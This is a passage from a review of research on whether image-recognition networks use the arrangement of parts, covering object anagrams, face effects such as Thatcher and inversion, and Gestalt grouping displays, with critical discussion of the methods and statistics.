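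If a network names a share *a* of the single images correctly, its score must lie between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. It scores *a* if it gets both images wrong in every pair where it makes a mistake, and 2*a* − 1 if its mistakes are spread over as many pairs as possible. A network that names 60 percent of the images correctly could therefore score anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

This also means that a network could score low either because it responds to the pieces regardless of their arrangement or because it is bad at recognising animals in black paint. If a network named each image correctly 49 percent of the time, and its mistakes on the two images in a pair were unrelated, it would score 24 percent.

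Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the painting style may be unfamiliar to the networks. But they argue that the main difficulty must be the configuration, because even networks with poor scores can name single anagram images. They don't report accuracy for single images, which would show how well this argument holds for each network. It would be even more useful to know how often a network gives both images in a pair the same label, as we would expect if it ignores arrangement.

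### How networks and people scored

For the human comparison, each participant saw all 144 images in random order. Each image appeared for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of random grey dots, and the participant then chose one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues describe the experiment as small but do not state the number of participants. They show the human score only as a dashed line on a graph, without giving its value. They write that the best networks approach the human level, which implies that people still did better.

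The 144 images form 72 pairs, which is the number of ways to choose a first and a second animal from the nine (9 × 8). Apart from rounding, the published percentages are all multiples of 1/72, so we can convert them into numbers of pairs and calculate a margin of error. The last column of the table gives a 95 percent confidence interval, treating the 72 pairs as a random sample of the anagrams the method could produce.

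| Network | Learned from | Both animals correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 56 of 72 | 77.78% | 67–86% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 56 of 72 | 77.78% | 67–86% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 of 72 | 61.11% | 50–72% |
| ViT-B/16 | Images with category labels | 17 of 72 | 23.61% | 15–35% |
| ResNet-50 | Images with category labels | 12 of 72 | 16.67% | 10–27% |
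| BagNet-33 | Images with category labels | 4 of 72 | 5.5% | 2–13% |
| BagNet-9 | Images with category labels | 2 of 72 | 2.78% | 1–10% |
| BagNet-17 | Images with category labels | 1 of 72 | 1.38% | 0–7% |

These are eight of the 86 trained networks in the study. The highest scorers were all vision transformers trained either with captions, like SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, or without labels, like DINOv2.

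With 72 pairs, the standard error of a score can be as large as 5.9 percentage points, so ViT-B/16's lead of five pairs over ResNet-50 could easily be luck. The gap of 39 pairs between ViT-B/16 and SigLIP is very unlikely to be luck.

Doshi and colleagues later made 1,440 pairs and tested all 86 networks again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, and the largest possible standard error fell to 1.3 points. The ranking therefore does not depend on which anagrams were in the original set. It might still depend on the generator and the painting style, which cannot be tested with more pairs of the same kind.

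### Two networks with the same design

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 are vision transformers of the same size, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 76.35 and 74.96 percent. But SigLIP named both animals in more than three times as many anagram pairs as ViT-B/16. Accuracy on photographs therefore appears to be a poor guide to whether a network can use the arrangement of pieces.

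The reason SigLIP did better is less clear. SigLIP learned from captions and ViT-B/16 from category labels, but their training images also differed. SigLIP's came from the web, are far more numerous and varied than ImageNet's, and presumably include many paintings. Doshi and colleagues also obtained the networks' answers differently. For SigLIP, they compared its embedding of the image with its embeddings of written category names, whereas ViT-B/16 had an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

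Networks trained on category labels can score higher. Other versions of ViT-B/16, which also learned from labels but encode patch positions differently, scored up to 52.77 percent.

ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right and ViT-B/16 got 17. Guessing would be expected to get about one right, and a network that completely ignored arrangement would get none, apart from any effect of the crop. These networks must therefore respond to something that changes when the pieces move. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, summarises the results too strongly when it says that convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on labels "fail" the test. The results are also difficult to reconcile with Baker and colleagues' view that convolutional networks have no sensitivity to global shape, although what the networks respond to need not be global shape.

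### Do the seams give the answer away?

When the pieces move, new patterns appear where their edges meet. In the wolf, an ear might span two pieces that lie far apart in the elephant. A grid of four by four pieces has 24 of these seams. The diffusion model is also used to make the picture convincing in both orders, so meaningful details can easily end up across the seams. A network could in principle identify each animal from such details without combining information from the whole figure.

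Doshi and colleagues called this strategy "border hacking" and tested it with BagNets, which respond only to small patches of an image and ignore their arrangement. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced these networks, which are modified versions of ResNet-50. The number in a BagNet's name, such as BagNet-9, is the width in pixels of the largest region any unit can respond to. BagNets do reasonably well on photographs. In Doshi and colleagues' tests, BagNet-9 labelled 41.38 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, BagNet-17 55.08 percent and BagNet-33 61.28 percent.

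Many of the windows these networks use include a seam. In a cropped anagram, about three-quarters of all possible 33-by-33-pixel windows cross at least one seam, as do about 41 percent of the 17-pixel windows and 21 percent of the 9-pixel ones. If small details at the seams were enough, BagNet-33 in particular should have done well, but it named both animals in only 4 pairs. That is slightly more than guessing would usually achieve, so the seams may contain a little usable information, but far too little to explain a score of 56.

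The design of the two ViT-B/16 networks also counts against the crudest version of the objection. After the crop, the seams lie 48, 112 and 176 pixels from the edge of the image, all multiples of 16, so every seam falls exactly between two patches. SigLIP therefore has to combine at least two patches to recognise a detail at a seam.

The BagNet result is good evidence that the networks don't rely on very small details at the seams. The paper's abstract goes further and says the result rules out border hacking altogether, but there are three reasons to doubt this.

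BagNets may fail for reasons unrelated to the seams. They are less accurate than the other networks even on photographs, and they may be particularly bad at recognizing animals in black paint. If a BagNet can hardly name any single anagram image, its failure on pairs is weak evidence about what the seams contain. Accuracy on single images would help here too.

A better network might also get more information from the same details. BagNets learned which small features matter in ImageNet photographs, and these may differ from the features at the seams of a painting. Training a BagNet on one set of anagrams and testing it on another would show how much information the seams contain.

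The most serious gap concerns regions of intermediate size. A window of 33 pixels is about half as wide as a piece, whereas an animal's head might cover two or four pieces. A network that recognised the wolf from its head and the elephant from its trunk could get both right while ignoring how the rest of the body was arranged. This would be more than border hacking, but much less than combining all sixteen pieces into a whole. Similarly, Baker and colleagues found with circles and squares that training on varied elements led networks to use a longer stretch of the outline but not the complete figure.

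There is some evidence against such a solution for DINOv2-B/14, because its score dropped when the experimenters stopped each patch from exchanging information with distant patches. One could test any network by covering the seams with grey bars or moving the pieces slightly apart. People could probably still recognise most of the animals, and a network that uses the overall arrangement should too.

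### Is this just shape bias again?

Researchers have several ways to raise a network's shape bias, and Doshi and colleagues checked whether three of them also raise the Configural Shape Score:

- training on stylised photographs
- adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes
- sparse activation, which keeps only the most active units in each layer and sets the rest to zero

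All three raised shape bias substantially but raised the Configural Shape Score little or not at all. In the test of adversarial training, which compared ten versions of ResNet-50, shape bias increased with the strength of the changes while the Configural Shape Score stayed about the same. Wen and colleagues similarly found that a ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs was no better at telling intact objects from disordered ones.

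Across all the networks, however, the two measures correlate at 0.64, so networks with a high shape bias tend to score well on anagrams. Shape bias accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the scores (0.64 squared). The correlation might be different for the usual shape bias, because Doshi and colleagues used a corrected version, the geometric mean of the usual value and the share of all images that the network labels by shape. This correction prevents a network from getting a high value just by giving few texture answers.

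They could raise even the corrected shape bias without changing the network. In the usual test images, the misleading texture covers both the object and the background. Removing it from the background raised shape bias about as much as stylised training does. Part of a low shape bias therefore comes from the texture around the object, which is unrelated to how well the network represents the object's shape.

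Results on the anagrams also differ from those on some other tests of arrangement. Plain vision transformers came close to people on hierarchical figures, but ViT-B/16 did poorly on the anagrams. Masked autoencoders did better than people at picking out the intact object in Wen and colleagues' test, but they are not among the top scorers on anagrams. The tasks differ enough to explain this. A network can give a disordered picture a different embedding from an intact one without working out which animal the pieces form, and only the anagrams require a correct name.

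### What else do high-scoring networks do well?

Networks with high Configural Shape Scores also tend to do well on other tests. The table gives the correlations across the 86 networks, along with those for shape bias.

| Test | Configural Shape Score | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs with added noise | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on the object and not the background | 0.76 | 0.32 |

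Doshi and colleagues report that the Configural Shape Score predicts both abilities significantly better than shape bias does. They found the same for two other tests. One measures how wide a range of detail, from coarse to fine, a network needs to recognise objects. The other treats each image as a sum of waves and swaps the waves' positions (their phase) between images to measure how much a network relies on them.

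These correlations do not show that sensitivity to arrangement makes a network resistant to noise or less dependent on backgrounds. The top scorers also tend to be large networks trained on very large image collections, and their size and training could improve all of these abilities. The anagrams are also unusual pictures, so a network that copes well with unusual pictures of any kind should do better on both anagrams and noisy photographs. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare networks that are similar in size, training data and accuracy on photographs.

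The significance test also treats the 86 networks as independent, although many are versions of the same model. They include the ten adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, eight versions of DINOv2, and six each of CLIP and SigLIP. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the published p-values suggest.

No independent team appears to have repeated the measurements yet. The 2026 abstract reports the same 86 networks, and *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), from the same Harvard group, looks inside the networks for the cause of DINOv2's advantage over a transformer trained on labels.

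## Are networks sensitive to the spacing and arrangement of facial features?

Telling people apart by their faces requires finer distinctions than telling apart the two different animals in an object anagram, because everyone's eyes, nose and mouth have the same basic layout. Networks trained to identify people respond strongly to changes in that arrangement. Comparisons with other networks suggest that face training is responsible for their responses to Thatcher faces and upside-down faces. The evidence on feature spacing comes only from face-trained networks, while the evidence on composite faces and the whole-part test comes from older models built to imitate the primate visual system.

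### Thatcher faces in three versions of one network

A Thatcher face has its eyes and mouth turned upside down, which people notice easily only when the face is upright. Jacob and colleagues computed the Thatcher index, which is positive for people, in three networks with the same layers as VGG-16. One was trained to name ImageNet objects, VGG-Face was trained to identify people, and the third had random weights. The test images came from 20 greyscale, front-view photographs of Indian faces. To make the Thatcher versions, a program located the eyes and mouth and vertically flipped the pixels in a box around each one.

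The results depended on the layer. In the fully connected layers, which come last, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | Index rises steadily | Index stays high |
| VGG-16, trained on objects | Positive in the fourth and fifth groups of layers | Positive at first, weakly negative in the final two |
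| VGG-16, random weights | No effect | No effect |

The article's abstract lists the Thatcher effect among the properties present in networks trained on objects, but its summary table marks the effect as present only in GoogLeNet and absent from VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. The table marks an effect as present only if it survives into the last fully connected layer, while the abstract apparently also includes an effect that appears in the middle of VGG-16 and then disappears. Jacob and colleagues say they have no adequate explanation for such temporary effects, but suggest that the network may need them for intermediate steps and not for the final label.

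Training on objects can therefore produce a Thatcher effect, but in VGG-16 the effect lasts to the end of the network only with training on faces. The object-trained network had probably learned something about faces too, because many ImageNet photographs include people, nearly always upright. However, the ImageNet categories do not require a network to tell people apart.

Rajesh and colleagues later found the effect in face-trained networks and concluded that exposure to objects or scenes alone is not enough to produce it. GoogLeNet is an exception if the earlier result is right. The networks they compared also differ in architecture, not just in training images. The face-trained convolutional networks in their ranking are versions of FaceNet, while the scene-trained ones are a ResNet and a DenseNet. The three versions of VGG-16 make a cleaner comparison because only their weights differ.

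### Could separate features produce a Thatcher effect?

The Thatcher index is a fairly good test of arrangement because it is zero for a unit that responds only to upright eyes, anywhere in the picture. When the faces are upright, the unit responds to the normal face but not to the Thatcher face, whose eyes are upside down. When both pictures are turned over, the Thatcher face has the upright eyes, so the unit responds only to that face. The index is zero because the difference between the two responses is equally large in both orientations.

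A positive index therefore requires units whose response to an eye depends on something else. That could be a nearby feature, such as the eyebrow or nose, or the eye's position in the picture. Developers usually train face-recognition networks on photographs cropped so that the eyes are in the upper half, and the fully connected layers of VGG-Face have separate weights for each position. A unit that responds to upright eyes only in the upper half would distinguish the two upright faces but not the two inverted ones, even if the rest of the face had no effect on its response. Shifting the faces within the picture would help separate these explanations.

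### Moving the eyes or replacing them

Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, compared changes in spacing with changes in the features themselves. They altered photographs of 48 women in four ways, each with two opposite versions:

- the eyes moved closer together or further apart
- the mouth moved up or down
- the eyes replaced with those of one of two other women
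- the mouth replaced with that of one of two other women

This gave 192 pairs of opposite versions. For each pair, Strehle and colleagues measured the distance between the two altered faces in the network's representation. They did not measure either face's distance from the original photograph.

They tested two face-trained convolutional networks with very different designs: an Inception-ResNet, whose layers combine filters of several sizes, and a ResNet with 27 convolutional layers. Just before its output, each network represented a face as a list of 512 numbers. The distance between two faces was one minus the cosine similarity of their lists.

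Both networks responded to all four kinds of change, and more to changes in spacing than to changes in features. Converting the published test statistics gives an average gap between the two of about 1.9 standard deviations in the Inception-ResNet and 2.1 in the ResNet, where the standard deviation measures how much the gap varied from face to face. The networks therefore responded more to spacing for nearly every woman's face, but these values don't show how many times larger the response was. Moving the mouth had more effect than moving the eyes, while replacing either had a similar effect. The two networks also agreed closely on which pairs differed most (r = 0.92).

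Strehle and colleagues did not match the spacing and feature changes in physical size. They moved the eyes or mouth until one of the experimenters judged the change just noticeable, with no numerical limit. They write that the spacing changes altered the photographs more than the feature changes did, and that equalizing the number of altered pixels would have produced some unnatural faces.

Instead, they computed the same distances directly from the pixels. Spacing changes also produced larger pixel distances than feature changes, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. The pixel distances correlated only weakly with the network distances, at about 0.3 for features and 0.2 for spacing. The physical difference between the photographs therefore explains only part of the networks' stronger response to spacing.

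Strehle and colleagues conclude that the networks enhanced spacing and left the features unchanged, because feature distances were about the same in the pixels and in the networks. The claim about features is weaker than the claim about spacing, because equal distances on the two scales need not represent equal differences. Pixel values are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two face photographs is always fairly high, whereas embedding values can be negative, so their similarities can vary more widely. Comparing the ratio of spacing distance to feature distance avoids most of this problem, and that ratio was larger in the networks than in the pixels.

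The changes may have been mismatched in the opposite direction for people. A barely noticeable spacing change is probably less obvious to them than replacing the eyes with another person's, even if it alters more pixels. If so, these networks could be more sensitive to spacing than people are. Strehle and colleagues tested no human participants and note that a direct comparison is still needed.

The experiment also can't show whether training on faces is necessary, because both networks had that training. Strehle and colleagues think it matters. A network trained to name objects has to treat all chairs alike, so it gains little from representing small differences between them. A network trained to identify people has to separate thousands of faces with the same layout, and small differences in spacing help it do so.

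This explanation is plausible, but pooling or another part of the design could strengthen the effect of spacing changes without any learning, just as pooling favours the large letter in hierarchical figures. Researchers could test this with a network that has random weights. According to Strehle and colleagues, developers train nearly all face-recognition networks on objects first and then on faces, so researchers could also test the effect of face training by applying the same test before and after the second stage.

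In *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, Strehle and Tong (2025) used artificial faces generated from a three-dimensional model. They describe earlier evidence on sensitivity to face shape as mixed, and report that a face-trained network showed a human-like preference for shape. Shape is broader than spacing because it includes the form of the nose or jaw as well as the distances between features.

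### How larger templates can produce three face effects

Tan and Poggio (2014), in *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing*, proposed a single cause for the composite, inversion and whole-part effects. They used HMAX, a four-layer model of the primate visual system. The first two layers detect edges at different angles. Each unit in the third layer compares regions of the image with a template, a stored record of the edge responses to one piece of a training face. The fourth layer keeps the best match for each template across all positions and sizes.

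Tan and Poggio changed only the size of the templates. At the scale they used, a face measured 17 by 22 units of the second layer. Small templates covered 4 by 4 units, roughly an eye or a nose, and large ones covered 12 by 12, enough for several features but less than half of the face. They took the templates from 50 male faces and tested the model on 50 others.

The formula for a unit's response shows how a large template can produce a composite effect. A related model by Farzmahdi, Rajaei and colleagues (2016), in *A specialized face-processing network*, uses

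R = e^(−γ‖I − P‖²)

where I is the list of edge responses in a region of the image, P is the template, and γ determines how quickly the response falls as the match gets worse. The squared distance is a sum over all the positions in the template. If the template covers part of the top half of a face and part of the bottom half, the sum splits into D_top and D_bottom, and the response becomes a product:

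R = e^(−γD_top) × e^(−γD_bottom)

The bottom half of the face therefore scales the unit's response to the top half. In an invented example, two composites have the same top half, which gives both a first factor of 0.8. Their bottom halves match the template with second factors of 0.9 and 0.5, so the responses are 0.72 and 0.40, although the top halves are identical. If the bottom halves slide sideways, neither matches well, and the second factors might fall to 0.2 and 0.15. The responses are then much closer together, at 0.16 and 0.12. A unit with a small template that covers only an eye has no second factor, so the bottom half cannot affect its response.

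Tan and Poggio dimmed the bottom half to a tenth of its brightness to simulate a person attending to the top half. They counted two composites as "same" if the distance between the model's responses was below a threshold, set so that the model was right on about 75 percent of the aligned pairs with identical tops. With large templates, the model was more accurate when the halves were misaligned, as people are. With small templates, alignment made no measurable difference. The small templates together covered the whole face, so the effect depended on how much of the face each unit covered.

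To test the effect of inversion, Tan and Poggio measured the average distance between all 1,225 pairs of the 50 test faces. Turning the faces upside down reduced the distances most with large templates, less with medium ones and least with small ones. One explanation is that the edges of an upside-down eye still somewhat resemble those of an upright eye, but no part of an upside-down face has an eye above a nose. The result held when they used only 100 large or 150 medium templates against 1,000 small ones, so the larger area covered by the bigger templates did not cause it.

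In the whole-part test, the model chose which of two pairs of eyes, shown alone or in a whole face, matched a face it had processed earlier. A large template includes some of the area around the eyes, so it matches either pair poorly when the eyes appear alone, which should make the right pair harder to distinguish from the wrong one. As expected, showing the whole face helped more with large templates than with small ones, though it helped with both.

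Tan and Poggio suggest that large templates could also explain sensitivity to spacing, because moving the eyes apart makes a face match a template of both eyes less closely. They did not test this, and they point out that a unit with such a template need not respond more to spacing than to the shape of the features.

Their experiment avoids a problem in studies of people, where comparing faces with objects changes the images as well as the processing. But they call the small-template results "object-like" without testing any objects. If a model with large templates of houses showed a composite effect for houses, the effect would depend on template size rather than on faces. The experiment also shows only that large templates are sufficient for the effects, so another mechanism could produce them too.

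The theory may nevertheless help explain why face training matters in modern networks. A unit near the end of VGG-16 can receive input from the whole image and still respond to only one small piece of it. One piece is often enough to identify an object, but identifying a person may require units that respond to several features together. Researchers could check this by covering different parts of a face and measuring how much of the face affects each unit in VGG-16 and in VGG-Face.

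### A model with a layer for identity

The model by Farzmahdi and colleagues complicates this account. It adds two layers to HMAX, based on groups of cells in the monkey brain that respond to faces. Each unit in the first added layer responds to a particular combination of template matches and tends to respond most strongly to faces seen from a certain angle. Each unit in the second combines several of these views, so it responds to a person from many angles. The model learned the connections from photographs of 50 people, each taken from 37 angles. It processed all the views of one person before the next, on the principle that faces seen close together in time usually belong to the same person.

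Farzmahdi and colleagues tested the layer of template matches and the final identity layer separately. In the identity layer, responses to upright faces differed more from each other than responses to inverted ones, and the model recognised identical top halves more often when the top and bottom halves were misaligned. This composite effect appeared at every threshold above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The template layer showed no clear composite effect and little or no inversion effect.

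This is surprising if large templates are enough, because the template layer had templates of four sizes, from 4 to 16 units wide, and the largest were wider than those that produced a composite effect for Tan and Poggio. The two results may still be compatible, since the faces may have been a different size relative to the templates, or the many small templates may have masked an effect from the large ones. The added layers also extend the idea of a large template, because a unit that compares a thousand template matches with a stored combination is sensitive to many parts of the face at once. Testing each template size separately in the second model would help show which explanation is right.

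Neither model was used to compare training on faces with training on objects. Both show how a system that already stores pieces of faces could produce these effects.

### Upside-down faces and the task a network learned

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, compared convolutional networks trained for different tasks. Networks trained to identify faces lost a disproportionate amount of accuracy when the faces were upside down, as people do. Networks trained on objects did not show this pattern, even when Dobs and colleagues also trained them to detect faces and matched the amount of face experience. Exposure to faces was therefore not enough to produce this pattern, and the networks had to learn to tell individuals apart.

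The effect does not require training with upright faces, or with faces at all. A network trained to distinguish cars was less accurate when the cars were upside down, and networks trained on upside-down faces did better with upside-down faces than with upright ones.

*The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) removed faces from the training data of an AlexNet. The resulting network had no face inversion effect and represented faces more like other objects. The lack of faces in training may not explain the missing effect, since the object-trained networks of Dobs and colleagues didn't show it either.

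Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, measured how the inversion effect grows with training. They trained 1,224 copies of VGG-16 on White adult faces, varying the number of people from 2 to 1,000 and the number of photographs of each from 1 to 300. They then tested how well the networks distinguished pairs of photographs of the same person from pairs of different people, using only people who were not in the training set. The score is the probability that a random same-person pair is closer together than a random different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

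| Photographs in training | Score for upright faces minus score for inverted faces |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.001 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.006 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.180 |

Performance with upright faces improved steeply with more training, while performance with inverted faces stayed low. Similarly, studies of children have found that the inversion effect grows with age mainly because recognition of upright faces improves. The gap between upright and inverted faces also grew for Asian faces, which were not in the training set, reaching 0.151. Among networks trained on 10,000 photographs, it made no consistent difference whether the photographs showed a few people many times or many people a few times.

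Part of the growth in the gap was unavoidable, because a network that can barely recognise upright faces has almost no accuracy to lose when they are turned over. Guy and colleagues also divided each gap by the upright score, but this doesn't fully correct for the problem because a network that is guessing scores 0.5. Dividing by the amount above 0.5 would be better. The more informative result is that extensive practice with upright faces improved recognition of inverted ones very little.

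### Does an inversion effect show that a network uses arrangement?

Psychologists often attribute the inversion effect in people to the loss of information about how features are arranged. The same inference is risky for a convolutional network, because a network that relied only on separate features could also fail with inverted faces. A filter that responds to an upright eye may respond poorly to an upside-down one. Thatcher and composite faces are better tests of arrangement because they change how one part of the face affects the response to another.

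The size of the effect also raises doubts. *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*, a conference abstract, reports that a standard convolutional network performed near chance on inverted faces, unlike people. Such a network may simply be unable to generalise to a new orientation.

The same abstract proposes a different cause for the human effect. The first visual area of the brain represents the image in roughly log-polar form, as a map whose two axes are distance from the centre of gaze and angle around it. Turning a face shifts its image along the angle axis. But the map has edges, so some neighbouring features end up at opposite ends, which disrupts their arrangement. A network trained on faces in this form still recognised half of the familiar faces when they were upside down. Inversion had much less effect on objects that the network had learned to name at the level of "dog"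 or "car", but it disrupted a network trained as an expert on dogs.

*The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested another explanation, that the brain processes upright faces with a specialised system and inverted faces as if they were ordinary objects. This is hard to test in people because the brain areas that respond to faces exchange signals with those that respond to objects. The network used in the study, VGG-Face, has no separate object system to exchange signals with. It represented inverted faces much as it represented objects, and often misclassified them as objects. This supports the explanation for this network, but the network may represent inverted faces and objects similarly only because both differ from everything in its training set.

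### Do faces need a mechanism of their own?

Dobs and colleagues conclude that the human effects result from optimisation for recognising faces, and that the computations involved may not be special to faces. The strongest evidence for this is the network trained on cars, which learned by the same general method as the face networks and had the same kind of inversion effect. Guy and colleagues also cite studies in which both people and networks had larger inversion effects when telling apart individual faces or birds than when telling apart categories of objects. Most people have far more practice with faces than even an expert has with birds, so a larger effect for faces does not by itself require a different mechanism.

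The disagreement is partly about what "face-specific" means. A network trained only to identify people becomes specialised for faces, and the object-trained networks do not show the same effects. This fits the view that human face recognition depends on a specialised system. But the car network counts against the stronger claim that such a system needs a kind of computation that is never used for other objects.

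Evolution may also supply some of the specialisation. Duchaine (2023) describes evidence that newborn babies, who have had very little practice with faces, look longer at upright faces than at inverted ones, respond to identity differently in the two orientations, and have stronger brain responses to upright faces. Duchaine and colleagues also studied a man born with his head upside down, and concluded that upright face perception depends on both evolved mechanisms and experience. Guy and colleagues cite this case as support for the role of experience, but accept that their networks show only that experience can be sufficient in an artificial system. Their networks learned from still photographs, each correctly labelled with a name, whereas babies see a few people continuously, from changing angles, and mostly without labels.

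In these studies, "experience" also covers both seeing faces and learning to identify them. Every photograph that Guy and colleagues used for training came with an identity to learn, so their results show the effect of more practice at identification, not of merely seeing more faces. Dobs and colleagues separated the two with the networks trained to detect faces, and found that training in detection was not enough.

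The evidence that optimisation explains these effects is strongest for inversion, but the inversion effect is also the weakest evidence of sensitivity to arrangement. The Thatcher illusion is a better test, and its results also support optimisation, though only a few networks have been tested. For composite faces and the whole-part test, the models of Tan and Poggio and of Farzmahdi and colleagues show possible mechanisms, but their designers built in the face templates. A more direct test would be to show the face, object and car networks of Dobs and colleagues the composite faces that Farzmahdi and colleagues used, which are freely available, along with composite cars made in the same way. If optimisation is enough to produce the composite effect, the face network should show it for faces and the car network should show it for cars.

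## Do networks respond to the whole patterns in Gestalt displays?

The parts of faces and animals appear in the same arrangements across many photographs, so a network may have learned each arrangement separately. Gestalt displays consist of dots, lines or corners whose arrangements don't recur in photographs in this way. Arranging these elements creates a property that no single element has, which psychologists call an emergent feature. For example, three dots can lie in a straight line, and three corners can enclose an area.

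Convolutional networks trained to name photographs respond to several emergent features, but mostly in their last layer, and their responses to more complex displays do not match the human pattern. The evidence on closure and illusory contours looks contradictory, largely because researchers have used those terms for different measurements.

### Adding the same dot to two images

Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the test for configural superiority, the effect where adding the same lines to every item helps people find the odd one. According to *Neural Signatures of the Configural Superiority Effect and Fundamental Emergent Features*, chimpanzees show this effect too, but rats do not, and only a few kinds of added context produce it, while most slow people down.

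The simplest displays start with a base pair, two images that each contain one dot in a different place. Adding identical dots to both images gives a composite pair, which can differ in one of three ways:

- Proximity: two dots are close together in one image and further apart in the other.
- Orientation: the line through the two dots slopes differently in the two images.
- Linearity: three dots line up in one image but not in the other.

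In human data from Pomerantz and Portillo, the added dots shortened the search by 0.38 seconds for proximity, 0.36 for linearity and 0.22 for orientation. For networks, Biscione and Bowers compared distances between activations:

configural effect = (d_composite − d_base) / (d_composite + d_base)

A positive value means that the added dots made the two images more different.

If a layer only adds up weighted pixel values, the effect is zero on a plain background, because the added dot contributes the same amount to both images and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A nonzero effect requires the layer to process the dots in combination.

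### Which networks and layers showed the human pattern?

Biscione and Bowers tested 16 networks on 500 random sets of dots. Eight were convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs, including three modelled on the primate visual system, and four were plain vision transformers. The other four learned without labels: two DINO transformers, a SimCLR convolutional network, and PredNet, which learns to predict the next frame of a video.

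In the output layer, the convolutional networks trained on labels responded to proximity and linearity, and half also responded to orientation. (The paper's discussion describes VGG-19 as an exception that generally failed the dot test.) The effects were usually largest for proximity and smallest for orientation, as in people. This agreement is encouraging but not a very demanding test, since three effects have only six possible orders and most of these networks learned from the same photographs.

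The transformers always responded to proximity but were inconsistent on the other two features. PredNet and both DINO networks showed the opposite of the human effect. Adding one dot to an empty background changed the activations of every network, so these results were not simply due to a failure to register the dots.

The human pattern was absent before the output layer. Early layers showed almost no effect, and in the middle layers the added dots made the images less distinguishable. Biscione and Bowers consider this a serious difference from people, whose brains respond to emergent features before the stage that identifies objects.

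The result in the early layers is weaker evidence than the result in the middle layers. Biscione and Bowers recorded activations before each layer's nonlinear step, so on a plain background the first layer had to give exactly zero. The next few layers have small receptive fields, which often contain only one of the dots. These facts don't explain the negative effects in the middle layers, which may come partly from pooling. If a unit keeps only the largest value in a region, a dot there changes its response from 0 to 1. When a dot is added to that region in both images, the unit responds with 1 to both, and the original difference disappears.

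The positive effects in the output layer could also come from stronger activations rather than from arrangement. If an extra dot made every activation 50% stronger, the distance between the images would also grow by 50%, and the configural effect would be (1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1) = 0.2. With cosine similarity, which ignores overall strength, the effects were much weaker and sometimes reversed. Biscione and Bowers prefer Euclidean distance because later computations can use the strength of activations. That is a fair reason to count strength as information, but it does not show that the information is about arrangement. The difference between proximity and orientation is better evidence that arrangement matters, because both conditions add exactly one dot.

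### Lines that form triangles

The second experiment used 17 sets of line figures and other simple shapes from the original work on configural superiority. People had benefited most from five of them, searching 40 to 180 percent faster. In the output layer, all the networks trained on labels showed a benefit for three of these five sets. Only Inception-v3 and two of the networks modelled on the visual system showed a benefit for all five.

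Five other sets had slowed people the most, but almost every network showed a benefit for at least one of them. This matters because a network that separates images better whenever they contain more lines would pass many tests of configural superiority.

Across all 17 sets, Biscione and Bowers found no significant correlation between human and network effects at the 0.01 level, although nearly all the correlations were positive. With so few sets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at that level, so the test could easily miss moderate agreement.

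In two of the successful sets, the added lines turned a sloping line into part of a triangle, a shape the networks might have learned from photographs. Biscione and Bowers changed the added lines to form unfamiliar shapes. Nearly all the effects remained, so familiarity with triangles was not the cause. Closure is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it.

AlexNet, and to a lesser extent VGG-19, also showed positive effects in the fully connected layers before the output. Most of the other convolutional networks have only one fully connected layer, the output itself, which may be why their effects appeared only there. None of the 16 networks had random weights, so the results don't show whether the effects depend on training.

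### Do networks fill in a missing contour?

Closure is the tendency to see separate fragments as one complete figure. In a Kanizsa figure, black discs, each with a wedge cut out, sit at the corners of an imaginary shape. People see a bright triangle or square with edges, called illusory contours, running between the discs where the page is blank.

Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, used Kanizsa squares whose sides bulge outwards ("fat") or inwards ("thin"), depending on how the discs are turned. They replaced AlexNet's thousand category outputs with a single unit and trained only that unit's connections, on 22,000 fat and thin figures with real curves drawn between the discs. The network misclassified 2.7 percent of new figures and could also classify figures without the curves.

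Accuracy alone cannot show how the network did this, because the angle of a single disc is enough to determine the answer. Baker and colleagues therefore added random noise to the images and lowered the contrast until the network was right about 75 percent of the time. By chance, the noise sometimes darkens the pixels where the side of a fat figure would run. If the network then answers "fat" more often, those pixels influence its decision. Averaging the noise from all "fat" trials and subtracting the average from all "thin" trials produces a map of the influential pixels.

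With 100,000 noisy images in each condition, the map included both the discs and the curves when the figures had real curves, but only the discs when they didn't. People who did the same task in an earlier study by Gold and colleagues were influenced by noise in the empty gaps as well as at the discs, as if they were judging a contour there.

This striking difference comes from only one network, and the method assumes that the system adds up evidence linearly, a limitation that Baker and colleagues acknowledge. A linear system would give each pixel a fixed weight, so its map would be the same with and without the curves. AlexNet's map changed, so a nonlinear step must have removed the influence of the gap. Perhaps units that detect lines have a threshold that faint noise can pass only when added to a real line. The training also allowed the network to rely on the discs, since every training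 figure contained both cues.

### Triangles with most of their sides missing

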